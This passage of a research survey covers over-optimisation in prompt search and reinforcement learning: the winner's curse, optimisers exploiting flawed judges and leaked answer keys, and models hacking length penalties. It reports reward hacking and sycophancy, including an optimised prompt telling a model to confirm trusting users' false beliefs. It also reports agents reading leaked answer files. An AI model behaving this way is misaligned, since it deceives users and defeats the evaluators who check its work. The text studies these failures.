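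Learning only from failures can lead to what Xu and colleagues call over-specialisation. In the same example, repeated updates from hard questions first raised accuracy to 88.9%, but by step 12 the prompt had grown to over 1,000 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 73.2%. They print a similar prompt for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Its instructions include defining what counts as a "project", with categories such as films and spinoffs, which can help with only a few questions. Another instruction is to check the conclusion against a known correct answer, which the model does not have.

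The version in the table that learned from wrong answers without a regression check still finished well above the starting prompt. This is consistent with the decline because Xu and colleagues return the prompt from the whole run that scored best on a validation set. A search can therefore find a good prompt, move on to worse ones, and still return the good one.

STEVE tries to prevent the decline during the search. In each round it writes three candidate prompts from critiques of four wrong answers. It tests the candidates on those four questions and on 20 others that the starting prompt answered correctly. It accepts a candidate only if

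improvement on the failures > λ × loss on the other questions.

Here λ, which is unrelated to length, starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 per step, so the test becomes stricter as the search goes on.

Xu and colleagues also varied the number of previously correct questions in this test. Accuracy on object counting was 92.0% with 5 questions, 95.7% with 20 and 91.0% with 40. A larger sample should make the check more reliable, so the drop at 40 is probably chance. The default settings scored highest in all three sensitivity tests. If they chose the defaults for that reason, the 95.7% is probably a little too high, because the best of several noisy results tends to be partly luck.

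### The winner's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased. The same effect is known as the winner's curse, and it is a form of regressional Goodhart. Let aᵢ be the true accuracy of prompt i and âᵢ its measured accuracy, which is correct on average. Let w be the prompt with the highest measured accuracy and b the one with the highest true accuracy. The winner's measured accuracy is never below that of b, so on average

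E[â_w] ≥ E[â_b] = a_b ≥ E[a_w].

The first step follows from the selection rule, the second from the lack of bias, and the third from the fact that no prompt has higher true accuracy than b. On average, the winner's score is therefore at least as high as its true accuracy, and the two averages are equal only if noise never affects the selection.

The size of the excess is easiest to calculate when all the prompts are equally good. If K prompts each have accuracy a, and the optimiser tests each on n separate questions, the winner's expected score is approximately

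a + κ × √(a(1 − a) / n).

The number κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87 for 20 draws. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%. If each is tested on 50 questions, the standard error is 5.7 points, and the winner appears to score about 90.6%. With 300 questions each, the standard error is 2.3 points, and the winner appears to score about 84.3%. The normal approximation slightly overstates the 50-question score, which is 89.9% when calculated exactly.

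The excess in the winner's apparent score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. The excess grows slowly with the number of prompts. With 300 questions, going from 20 prompts to 100 raises the winner's apparent score only from 84.3% to 85.8%.

Optimisers usually test all prompts on the same questions, which reduces the overestimate of the winner's score because an easy set raises every score together. If the prompts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner in the 50-question example would appear to score about 87.5%. The overestimate also shrinks when the prompts differ in quality, because the choice of winner then depends less on luck. For three options of equal value, the expected overestimate is 0.85 standard errors. According to Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), it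 falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard error apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart.

In the example of 20 equal prompts, the inflated score does not reduce accuracy on the task. Every prompt is 80% accurate, so the user gets an 80% prompt whichever one wins, and is wrong only to expect 90%. This is not over-optimisation, because neither the true objective nor the exact proxy has changed.

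### Validation and test scores in real searches

Several studies from 2026 have measured this gap. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) ran GEPA with validation sets of different sizes, using Qwen3.5-4B as the task model, and scored the returned prompts on 600 questions not used in the search. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types, and in Banking77 it sorts bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request. The figures are averages over five runs, each with a budget of 1,000 scored answers.

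| Task | Validation questions | Gain on validation set | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| TREC | 256 | 15.9 points | 18.9 points |
| Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |
| GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 point | −0.4 points |

With 16 validation questions, GEPA's own scores greatly exaggerated its progress, but the prompts it returned were about as good as those it returned with 256. The smaller set left more of the budget for searching. Within 1,000 scored answers, GEPA could revise its prompts about 40 times with 16 questions and only 3 to 5 times with 256.

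MIPROv2 did benefit from more validation data on TREC. Its true gain was 5.8 points with 16 questions and 11.4 with 256. It chose from almost the same list of instructions in both settings, so with 16 questions the noise made it miss better prompts already on its list.

Mitra and Mahmud found a smaller gap. Across 17 searches that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions. Their optimiser also received validation examples as feedback, so some of the gap could come from fitting those examples rather than from lucky selection. Of the 12 searches that improved validation accuracy, three lowered test accuracy, at least two of them by only one question.

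In *SPLICE* (2026), a prompt search on SST-5, a task of rating the sentiment of film reviews, improved the validation score by 5.9 points but the test score by only 0.1. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the optimiser picked its best prompt using 24 tasks graded by a judge whose scores vary from run to run. The winner's validation score exceeded its held-out score by 0.034 to 0.160, depending on the random seed. Some prompts contained answers from the training tasks, but removing them did not lower the prompts' reward, so the paper attributes the gap mainly to the winner's curse.

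Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated the gain that chance alone would produce. They took the question-by-question differences between the selected prompt and the starting prompt, shifted them to average zero, and flipped their signs at random. They simulated as many prompts this way as the optimiser had tested, kept the best one, and repeated the process 20,000 times. The table shows their results for DeepSeek V4 Flash with GEPA and SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions that the model reads before each task.

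| Search | Prompts tested | Validation gain | Median gain by chance | Change on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | +6.0 | 1.9 | +4.4 |
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | +1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | +6.0 | 6.2 | +0.4 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | +0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |

Two searches on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, had the same validation gain of 6 points. One search tried 3 prompts on 100 questions, and its gain mostly carried over to the test set. The other tried 20 prompts on 50 questions. Its gain was no larger than chance would typically produce, and it almost disappeared on the test set.

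The 6.2-point loss on HotpotQA is harder to interpret, because SkillOpt adds a document to the prompt even when it accepts no edits, and that document may have caused some of the loss. With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt accepted a single edit that raised the HotpotQA validation score by 15.6 points, but the test score fell by 3.2 points. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for this result.

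Selecting prompts by an inflated score can still yield a better one. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compared selected prompts with the other candidates from the same searches on test questions not used for selection. The selected prompt beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points.

### When selecting on noise lowers true accuracy

Noise lowers true accuracy when the search already has a good prompt and most of the proposed replacements are worse. Suppose the current prompt is 80% accurate, a rewrite is 76% accurate, and the optimiser tests each on a separate set of 50 questions. The rewrite gets the higher score about 27% of the time. If the optimiser accepts it, the score goes up and true accuracy falls by 4 points. With 300 questions per prompt, the rewrite scores higher about 11% of the time. A length penalty raises the risk if the worse prompt is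 also shorter, as in the calculation for batches of one example.

Harmful rewrites are common. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored every candidate on the held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the model and task. Hu and Tang also show that if every rewrite is harmful and the search uses new questions in each round, true accuracy drifts downwards while every accepted change appears to be an improvement.

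In a preregistered experiment with eight runs per setting, selection inflated scores far more than it reduced true accuracy. The final prompts scored 13 to 20 points higher on the 16 questions used for selection than on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The clearest harm from using only 16 questions was a smaller improvement on TREC, where the smaller of two Qwen models gained 13.7 points, compared with 24.2 with 256 questions. On Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points with 16 questions, while true accuracy changed by −0.6, which is within the margin of error.

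Searches that started from a good prompt had less room to improve accuracy, but they still did not clearly reduce it. With 16 questions, the searches appeared to improve accuracy by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

Reusing the same questions may explain why there was so little damage. Once a prompt has won with a lucky score, later candidates must beat that score on the same questions. This keeps slightly worse rewrites from replacing the prompt, but can also block slightly better ones. Hu and Tang drew 64 new questions each round in one small experiment on TREC with three runs. The search accepted twice as many changes, a larger share of them were harmful, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

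## Prompts that exploit the scorer

Unlike a prompt that scored well by luck, a prompt that exploits a flaw in the scorer keeps its advantage when the optimiser tests it on new questions, because the same scorer grades the answers. The flaw may be in the judge, the answer key, the success criteria or the program that reads the outputs.

### Failures in production searches

Wahi's field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes eleven kinds of failure in prompt searches that ran over several months in 2026. The searches used ten suites of test cases. Nine came from the review of contracts and compliance policies, and the tenth involved rating code quality.

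In an early prototype, the search was rewriting the instructions for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 on several scales. It replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without the rating fields the program expected, and the program silently recorded a 3 on every scale. The average distance from the reference ratings fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, so the search selected the broken prompt. A person found the mistake during an audit.

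A constant 3 won because the original judge gave too many 4s and 5s. Average error penalises a consistent bias and gives no credit for telling good code from bad. Suppose experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the programs perfectly, but its average error is 1 point. Recording a 3 every time gives an average error of only 0.5. Testing on more programs like these would not help, because the useless prompt gets the better score even when the error is measured exactly. Checking whether the judge's ratings rose and fell with the experts' would have exposed the useless prompt.

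The case of copied vocabulary came from a search on compliance reviews. One judge compared the agent's explanation of each problem with a human reviewer's, and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimiser told the agent to open every explanation with boilerplate full of those words, and the share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%.

Some of that rise may have come from correcting the judge's mistakes. Wahi also describes a case in which the agent and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement, but explained it differently. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase. If other sound explanations had failed for the same reason, adding the expected words would have made some verdicts more accurate. Only people grading the explanations could determine how much of the gain came without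 any improvement in them.

The two percentages are also based on very few cases, since no compliance suite has more than 19. If both come from a single suite, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. In that case, the number of explanations graded must have changed between the two measurements.

The corrupted label did more damage. A program that turned reviewers' feedback into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever it didn't find a particular piece of text, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. As a result, an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses was labelled "compliant". The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the search counted this as a false alarm, and the optimiser then deleted the tax-compliance rules from the prompt. This is over-optimisation in the strict sense, because the score went up while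 the agent got worse at its job.

In the experiments by Melcer and colleagues, wrong training labels did little harm, because the searches mostly learned general advice. Here the wrong label matched a change that the optimiser could easily make. Suppose a rule changes the agent's verdict on k cases in a suite, and w of those cases have the wrong label. With the rule, the agent agrees with the label on k − w of them. Without it, the agent agrees on w. Deleting the rule therefore raises the score if

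w > k / 2.

In a suite of 17 cases, a tax rule might matter to only one, so a single wrong label could get the rule deleted. A larger suite would protect the rule only if most of the additional labels were right, and the faulty program could have corrupted those in the same way.

Leaked answers also made scores useless for comparing prompts. In early runs, agents could open files left over from previous evaluations, which contained the expected answers. Agents on a suite of 47 contract cases found these files and passed every case. Without the files and the tools to read them, the pass rate was 68.1%. Wahi noticed the leak because one case was impossible to pass without seeing the answer key, which treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation.

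Across six suites, the runs with leaked answers all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. A search can't use the score to choose among prompts that all reach 100%, but if only some prompts lead the agent to the files with the leaked answers, it will favour those prompts. Wahi's records include three proposed changes with instructions for the agent to read files or run commands, though these may have had an innocent purpose.

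Scoring rules can also penalise good answers. The compliance suites checked whether the agent quoted the right passage by comparing the set of tokens A in its quotation with the set B in the reviewer's:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The quotation passed if J was at least 0.5. If the reviewer marked a passage with 60 distinct tokens and the agent quoted only the 25 that mattered, J would be 25/60, or 0.42, and the answer would fail. Wahi reports that correct quotations failed this way. An optimiser could raise the score by telling the agent to quote whole provisions, which would make its answers longer but no more useful.

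The code judge was also too lenient. It rated a service that leaked memory in a busy loop 4 out of 5 for robustness, while the human expert rated it 1. It praised another program's error handling as defensive when the code discarded every error. Four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions did not improve its exact agreement with the reference ratings, which started at 46.3% and stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. Agreement rose to 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. Over the whole campaign, matches rose from 25 to 28 out of 54 code directories, so chance could explain the gain.

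The reference ratings are uncertain because engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39. Wahi reports that a judge prompt tuned on 15 directories matched 80% of the ratings for those directories but only 51.9% for the full set, and attributes the drop to overfitting. If the engineers scored those same 15, the judge matched 12 of the 15 human ratings and 16 of the 39 model ratings, so some of the drop could be due to the switch from human to model ratings.

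Wahi is the report's only author, and outsiders cannot repeat the searches because the systems are internal. The pass rates come from single runs, although repeating an unchanged suite usually moved the result by no more than one case. The ten suites have between 9 and 100 cases each, and seven have fewer than 20. All the models belong to one family. According to the main text, a person caught the placeholder after the search had promoted it, but a table lists the same incident among the changes that automatic checks blocked.

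Despite these limits, a single well-described case is enough to show that a search can select a prompt with no rubric. But Wahi recorded the failures while working on other things, so the list doesn't show how common each one is.

### Prompt hacking

A prompt can also score well by requiring more than the user asked for. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) calls this prompt hacking and defines it as adding unnecessarily restrictive constraints so that the output is more likely to meet the criteria.

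They studied it on IFEval, a benchmark of writing requests in which a program checks requirements such as word counts and banned words. They kept the 148 of its 541 requests that GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts. The optimiser rewrote each request separately. The examples below come from their published optimised prompts.

| Original requirement | Requirement in the optimised prompt |
|---|---|
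| At least 50 sentences | Exactly 65 sentences |
| Fewer than 200 words | At most 150 words |
| Use "unfortunately" 3 to 5 times | Use "unfortunately" exactly 3 times |
| End with a set phrase | End with the phrase and use it nowhere else |

Many of these changes are sensible safety margins. Language models often miscount words, so a person who needed fewer than 200 might well ask for 150, and the text would still meet the user's request. Prompt hacking is therefore a broader category than reward hacking, since it can include tighter limits that don't exploit a flaw in the score.

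Other constraints clearly make the result worse. One request was for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, with a set phrase at the end. TextGrad's version of the prompt grew to 4,002 characters. It banned quotation marks, apostrophes, accented letters and contractions, and included a long checklist for checking the characters in the last line. The scoring program checks for the closing phrase, so the poem's loss of dialogue and natural speech would not lower its score. PrefPO, the optimiser that Singhal and colleagues propose, reached the same 100% pass rate with a 350-character prompt.

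The way they selected prompts probably encouraged wide margins. They chose the first prompt whose outputs passed in all 20 runs or, if there was none, the one with the highest pass rate. A prompt that works 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of passing 20 runs in a row, while one that works 99% of the time has an 82% chance. A tighter limit that removes the last few failures therefore makes a prompt more likely to be selected, even if it makes the writing worse.

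In PrefPO, one model compares the outputs of two prompts, without access to the prompts themselves, and picks the output that better meets the criteria, giving reasons. Another model then rewrites the losing prompt. A variant called PrefPO-Minimal adds an instruction to change as little as possible. The table shows how often a judge flagged each method's prompts as hacking.

| Prompts | Flagged as hacking | Passed all 20 runs | Length relative to the original |
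|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 12.8% | – | 1 |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% | 14.7 |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% | 4.7 |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 |

TextGrad's small lead over PrefPO in pass rate is well within the margin of error, but the difference in flagged prompts is far too large to be due to chance. Singhal and colleagues hypothesise that comparing two outputs leads to more cautious edits than criticising a single one, and that constraints accumulate less in PrefPO because it revises only the losing prompt.

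Prompt length may explain much of the gap. The judge is instructed to check every line of a prompt for extra restrictions, so a prompt with more lines has more chances to fail. If each stretch of added text as long as the original request has the same independent chance of triggering a flag, on top of the 12.8% baseline, PrefPO's rate implies that this chance is about 8.5%. TextGrad's rate would then be about 74%. This rough calculation, which relies on average lengths, suggests that TextGrad's prompts attract more flags mainly because they contain much more text, and only partly because each addition is worse.

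The rates also depend on a single judge, GPT-4.1, which voted three times on each prompt. Its votes were unanimous for 83% of TextGrad's prompts and 91% of PrefPO's, but it could have made the same mistake in all three votes. Sixteen employees of Distyl AI, the company behind PrefPO, rated some prompts for readability and ease of maintenance, but nobody checked the hacking verdicts by hand.

The judge flagged 19 of the 148 original requests, which no optimiser had changed. One asked for startup ideas for developing regions and specified that the answer should be in English. The judge labelled this an unnecessary restriction because the scoring program didn't check the language, but the user presumably wanted the answer in English.

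The judge can also miss harmful changes, because its instructions cover only structure and formatting, not restrictions on content. The 86% figure therefore doesn't measure how many of TextGrad's prompts would disappoint a user. To measure that, people would have to compare the outputs of the original and optimised prompts.

### Exploits that the prompt states openly

A prompt optimiser can influence the task model only through text, so a person can in principle read what the search has learned. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested this in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* by building three environments with deliberately flawed rewards and comparing GEPA with reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to increase a reward.

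- Hinted multiple choice uses questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Half of them come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward is for following the hint when there is one, and for answering correctly otherwise.
- In targeted sycophancy, simulated users describe false or speculative beliefs. Notes from past conversations show that some users follow AI advice uncritically, while others check it. The model earns reward for agreeing with the trusting users.
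- In word chains, the model links words through common phrases, for example from "rock" to "roll" to "dice", and then criticises its own chain. The grader reads this criticism, so a model that admits a weak link may lose reward.

GEPA's prompts often described the exploit in plain English. One prompt for the sycophancy environment instructed the model to look through the notes and classify the user as a "Skeptic" or a "Believer". The model was then to tell a sceptic that there was no scientific evidence for the belief, or to confirm a believer's suspicion and cite hidden surveillance or quantum mechanics.

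Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA with reinforcement learning using systems that exploited the reward at similar rates. They checked whether GEPA's system prompts described the exploit and whether the models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it in their written reasoning. A significant majority of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent exploitation described it. The trained models mentioned it less consistently in all three environments. In the sycophancy environment, they only sometimes admitted that they did not believe what they were telling the user, and they very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

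The choice of environments favours this result. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately picked tasks in which a model can exploit the reward without written reasoning. Agreeing with a user takes no planning, so a trained model need not mention it in its reasoning. They note that exploits in coding tasks usually show up in the reasoning because they take several steps. The advantage of reading the prompt may be smaller in those tasks.

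A search returns one prompt, which a reviewer can read before anyone uses the system. But a trained model writes new reasoning for every question, so a reviewer who has read a thousand answers may still not have seen how the model behaves on a rare kind of input.

### Removing the exploit from the prompt

If a prompt states the exploit, a developer can delete the instructions that describe it. Biddulph and Carroll call this prompt sanitisation. A language model removes those instructions and leaves the rest of the prompt. This generally lowered the reward that the search had optimised, raised the true reward, and made the model exploit the flaw less often.

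This is direct evidence that the proxy and the true objective conflict. The same sentences raised the proxy score and lowered the true reward, so no amount of extra data would have led the search to drop them. It does not prove over-optimisation, which would require the true reward to have fallen during the search. A prompt can contain an exploit and still be better than the one the search started from, if the useful advice it gained outweighs the harm.

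Biddulph and Carroll also developed a way to shorten prompts by removing text that does not contribute to the reward. In the sycophancy example, this removed most of the advice on style and formatting but kept the instructions for telling sceptics from believers. A prompt-length penalty would probably have a similar effect, because an exploit can raise the score by more than the penalty for its length, while a legitimate instruction that has no effect on the flawed reward only adds to the penalty. Shortening a prompt makes an exploit easier to spot, but it can also remove the good advice around it.

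Sanitisation sometimes reduced exploitation of the reward without stopping it, because the language model deleted the main description of the exploit but left phrases that still encouraged it. In the multiple-choice environment, some hints looked like a Python script for grading the answers. A prompt that described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the answer from the script more often. In the sycophancy environment, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model endorse the user's beliefs. Examples of the exploit had a similar effect.

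Biddulph and Carroll think that a careful person would notice such phrases. That seems likely for the script, but the request for jargon could pass as a harmless choice of style. They also knew which flaws they had built into the rewards. Exploits are harder to spot for a developer who doesn't know the scorer's flaws, because an exploit can look like ordinary advice about the task, as the false rule against answering "unknown" did in Web of Lies.

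Some exploits never appear in the prompt because the model already uses them. In an early version of the word-chain task, the user asked the model to explain "with a ruthlessly critical eye" how strong each phrase was. The model often wrote no criticism even before optimisation, so the prompt optimised by GEPA did not necessarily mention this behaviour. To give the search an exploit to discover, Biddulph and Carroll had to change the request to ask for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid.

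Reading the prompt is also a poor way to find deletions. When Wahi's optimiser removed the tax rules, nothing in the remaining prompt looked suspicious. The same is true when a length penalty removes the refund rule or a request to show working. A reviewer would notice the loss only by comparing the new prompt with an earlier one. Sanitisation could not repair it, because there is no harmful sentence to remove.

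### Loophole discovery by prompting and by weight training

Prompt search may find fewer exploits than reinforcement learning, since it cannot change the model's weights. In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three environments, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Showing GEPA some of a trained model's answers, even without the model's reasoning, narrowed the gap. A lower reward can be preferable when the reward is flawed.

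Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated rule systems, in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration, and asked a model for plans that would score well under the rules. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions and calculated the outcome. One rule system, for airline tickets, rewards travellers for reaching their destination cheaply. A traveller can exploit it by booking a cheaper flight that stops at their destination on the way to somewhere further away, and getting off at the stopover.

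Thirty-two of the environments use real rules with loopholes that regulators later closed by amendment. Liu and colleagues removed these amendments and measured recall, the share of them that a method's plans would have made necessary. Another 20 environments have invented rules with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes to fictional worlds.

They tested four methods with the same number of attempts:

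- Best-of-N generates all its plans in one round, without feedback.
- IterPrompt asks the same model again and again, and each time adds rules to the prompt that close the loopholes already found.
- EvoPrompt keeps a population of candidates and uses a language model to combine and alter them.
- Reinforcement learning also receives the added rules, and updates the weights of the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

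All of the prompting methods search for good plans within a single rule system, whereas GEPA searches for instructions that help with new questions. The results therefore concern prompting in a broad sense and provide little evidence of how GEPA or TextGrad would perform.

The largest gap appears in one environment about engagement on social media. IterPrompt's highest score there was 720, and reinforcement learning reached about 25 times as much. The results across all the environments look very different:

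| Method | Recall, real rules | Recall, invented rules | Recall, fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| IterPrompt | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real rules, 7.5 points ahead of best-of-N. It was 8.5 points behind best-of-N in the fictional worlds and level with EvoPrompt on the invented rules.

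A factor of 25 in one environment is weak evidence of the methods' general strength, partly because the units of the score are arbitrary. Adding 10,000 points to every outcome would not change the difference between the two plans, but the scores would become about 28,000 and 10,720, a ratio of only 2.6. A single loophole can also produce a high score, whereas recall depends on how many different loopholes a method finds. The score of 720 is also the best result from IterPrompt, which had the lowest recall of the four methods on the real rules.

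The ranking of the methods also depends on the kind of environment. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the number of loopholes. Real regulations have several that interact, so a method benefits from continuing to learn after the rules close one. A planted environment has less left to find after a method discovers the main loophole, so many varied attempts in one round may be enough.

That explanation is incomplete, because the invented and fictional environments contain the same loopholes. Moving them to a fictional world changed only the story, yet it raised the recall of best-of-N from 44.2% to 60.6%, above reinforcement learning, which stayed at about 52%. With only 20 environments in each set, a few unusual ones could also have a large effect.

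The choice of training set also matters. A version of the model trained only on the real rules did more than 15 points better on both planted sets than models trained directly on those sets. That would put reinforcement learning ahead of every prompting method on all three sets. However, this was the best of several saved versions, so the winner's curse may have inflated its result.

On the real rules, 91% of the reinforcement learning plans matched a known amendment, compared with 79% of EvoPrompt's. A judge rated EvoPrompt's plans as more severe but less specific and much less feasible, which Liu and colleagues attribute to invented details about the institutions. A loophole that depends on invented details would do little harm outside the simulation. The judge that matched plans to amendments was also a language model, but in this case people checked it, and it agreed with them on 93 of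 100 pairs.

Some of the recall on real rules may come from memorisation, since news reports and policy documents describe these loopholes and may have been in the model's training data. All four methods use the same model, so this would not explain why reinforcement learning did better. But it does mean that 61% probably overestimates how often the method would find a loophole that nobody has written about.

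When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model whether its own plans were exploitative, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes. It was better at recognising plans with explicit legal or ethical language than plans that relied on ambiguous procedures. A language model used to sanitise an optimised prompt could have the same weakness.

Stronger penalties did not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues multiplied the deductions in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20. Larger deductions delayed the first successful loophole, but reinforcement learning still found most of the known ones at a factor of 20. For a plan that complies with the added rules, the training reward depends on how its score ranks within its group and whether it beats the best score so far, so a larger deduction matters only if it changes one of those comparisons. A plan that triggers no deduction keeps its full score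 at any factor.

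## Length penalties in reinforcement learning and machine translation

A penalty on length can make a bad outcome optimal even in a problem small enough to solve exactly. The standard example is a grid world from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in which an agent receives a fixed penalty for every step until it reaches an exit. The same trade-off arises when developers train reasoning models to write fewer tokens. It also appears in machine translation models that have already been trained.

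### A cost per step

The grid has three rows and four columns, with a wall in one square. The agent starts in a corner. The opposite corner is an exit worth +1, and the square next to it is an exit worth −1. Hahsler's *MDP* implements the textbook's version, in which a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. Each ordinary step subtracts 0.04 from the reward.

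The best behaviour depends on the reward for each step. Chen, in *Markov Decision Processes*, gives these ranges:

| Reward per step | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits and stay in the grid forever |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round to the good exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the good exit, at some risk of slipping into the bad one |
| Below −1.6284 | Take the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |

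If moves never slipped, an agent in the square beside the bad exit could leave at −1 in one move or at +1 in two. The bad exit would save one step but lose 2 points, so it would be the better choice if the penalty per step were greater than 2.

When slips are included, an agent that heads for the good exit from this square gets an average exit value of 0.75 after 2.33 moves, while one that heads for the bad exit gets −0.82 after 1.38 moves. The break-even penalty per move is the value lost divided by the moves saved, 1.57 / 0.95 ≈ 1.65. This is slightly above Chen's threshold, which may explain why Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, still points the agent in this square towards the good exit.

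The formula matches the one for the break-even penalty weight in CROP, with steps in place of tokens. The agent knows the whole grid and every probability, so noise does not affect the result. A designer who wanted the agent to reach the good exit and added a step cost only to discourage wandering would have set the cost too high.

### How length enters the reward

To train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, a program samples several answers to each question and gives each a reward. It then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question:

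advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. Developers have added length to the reward R in several ways:

- **Linear penalty.** In the form that Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse, a correct answer of ℓ tokens earns 1 − γℓ and a wrong answer earns 0.
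- **Truncation.** Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, give an answer its normal reward if it fits within a limit, usually 4,000 tokens, and 0 if it does not.
- **Step penalty.** Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, count paragraphs instead of tokens. If S is the number of paragraphs in an answer and S* is the smallest number in any correct answer to the same question, a correct answer earns 1 − β(S − S*).

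CROP penalises the length of every answer, while the linear penalty here applies only to correct answers. Truncation resembles a cap on prompt length, since neither penalises tokens below the limit.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a harsher rule, which gives −1 to an answer that runs over the length limit and 0 to a wrong answer within it. The aim was to deter endless repetition, which affected about 10% of the model's outputs in early tests. But the rule also penalises careful work on a hard problem if it runs over the limit, so a model that is likely to run out of room scores better by guessing.

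### Step Pruner

Wu and colleagues call their method Step Pruner. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and compared a penalty on paragraphs with a penalty on tokens. The table gives accuracy and average answer length on MATH500 and GSM8K.

| Training | MATH500: accuracy (tokens) | GSM8K: accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% (4,053) | 85.6% (508) |
| GRPO without a length penalty | 93.0% (3,009) | 88.8% (919) |
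| Paragraph penalty | 92.0% (1,353) | 89.0% (344) |
| Token penalty | 64.2% (598) | 66.6% (92) |
| Both penalties | 72.0% (502) | 61.8% (109) |

The right baseline is GRPO without a length penalty, because training on maths problems raises accuracy by itself. Compared with that baseline, accuracy on MATH500 was 1.0 point lower with the paragraph penalty and 28.8 points lower with the token penalty.

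However, the two penalties also differed in strength. Wu and colleagues deducted 0.01 per paragraph and 0.001 per token. Liu and colleagues found that the same untrained model averaged 34 tokens per paragraph on another set of competition problems. At that rate, 1,000 extra tokens make up about 29 paragraphs, for which the paragraph penalty deducts 0.29. The token penalty deducts 1.0, which cancels the whole reward for a correct answer. Any correct answer more than 1,000 tokens longer than the shortest one could therefore score lower than a short wrong answer. A fair test would have matched the two penalties per token.

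Other results in the same paper suggest that penalising token count need not severely reduce accuracy. ShorterBetter, an earlier method that penalises tokens beyond the shortest correct answer, reached 90.4% on MATH500 with 1,086 tokens, fewer than Step Pruner used. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, it scored 43.3% against Step Pruner's 50.0%, a difference of two questions out of 30.

The paragraph penalty could also be exploited. The model first removed unnecessary paragraphs, then began merging several steps into one long paragraph, which lowered the count without shortening the answer. With a penalty ten times as strong (β = 0.1), merging started earlier and the final answers were longer than with weaker penalties. Merging made the text denser and harder to read. Accuracy on MATH500 stayed high at every penalty strength, so this was reward hacking but not over-optimisation.

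Wu and colleagues justify counting paragraphs with a test on 2,000 answers, in which the number of paragraphs correlated at 0.66 with the number of reasoning steps that Gemini 2.5 counted. But these answers came from the untrained model, which had not been rewarded for merging steps. The instructions also told Gemini to count short paragraphs, so its step counts were partly paragraph counts. Once training rewarded a low paragraph count, the count became a poorer guide to the number of steps.

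Their remedy is to stop training when the total number of tokens stops falling. This works because merging can be detected when the paragraph count falls but the token count does not.

### When the reasoning disappears

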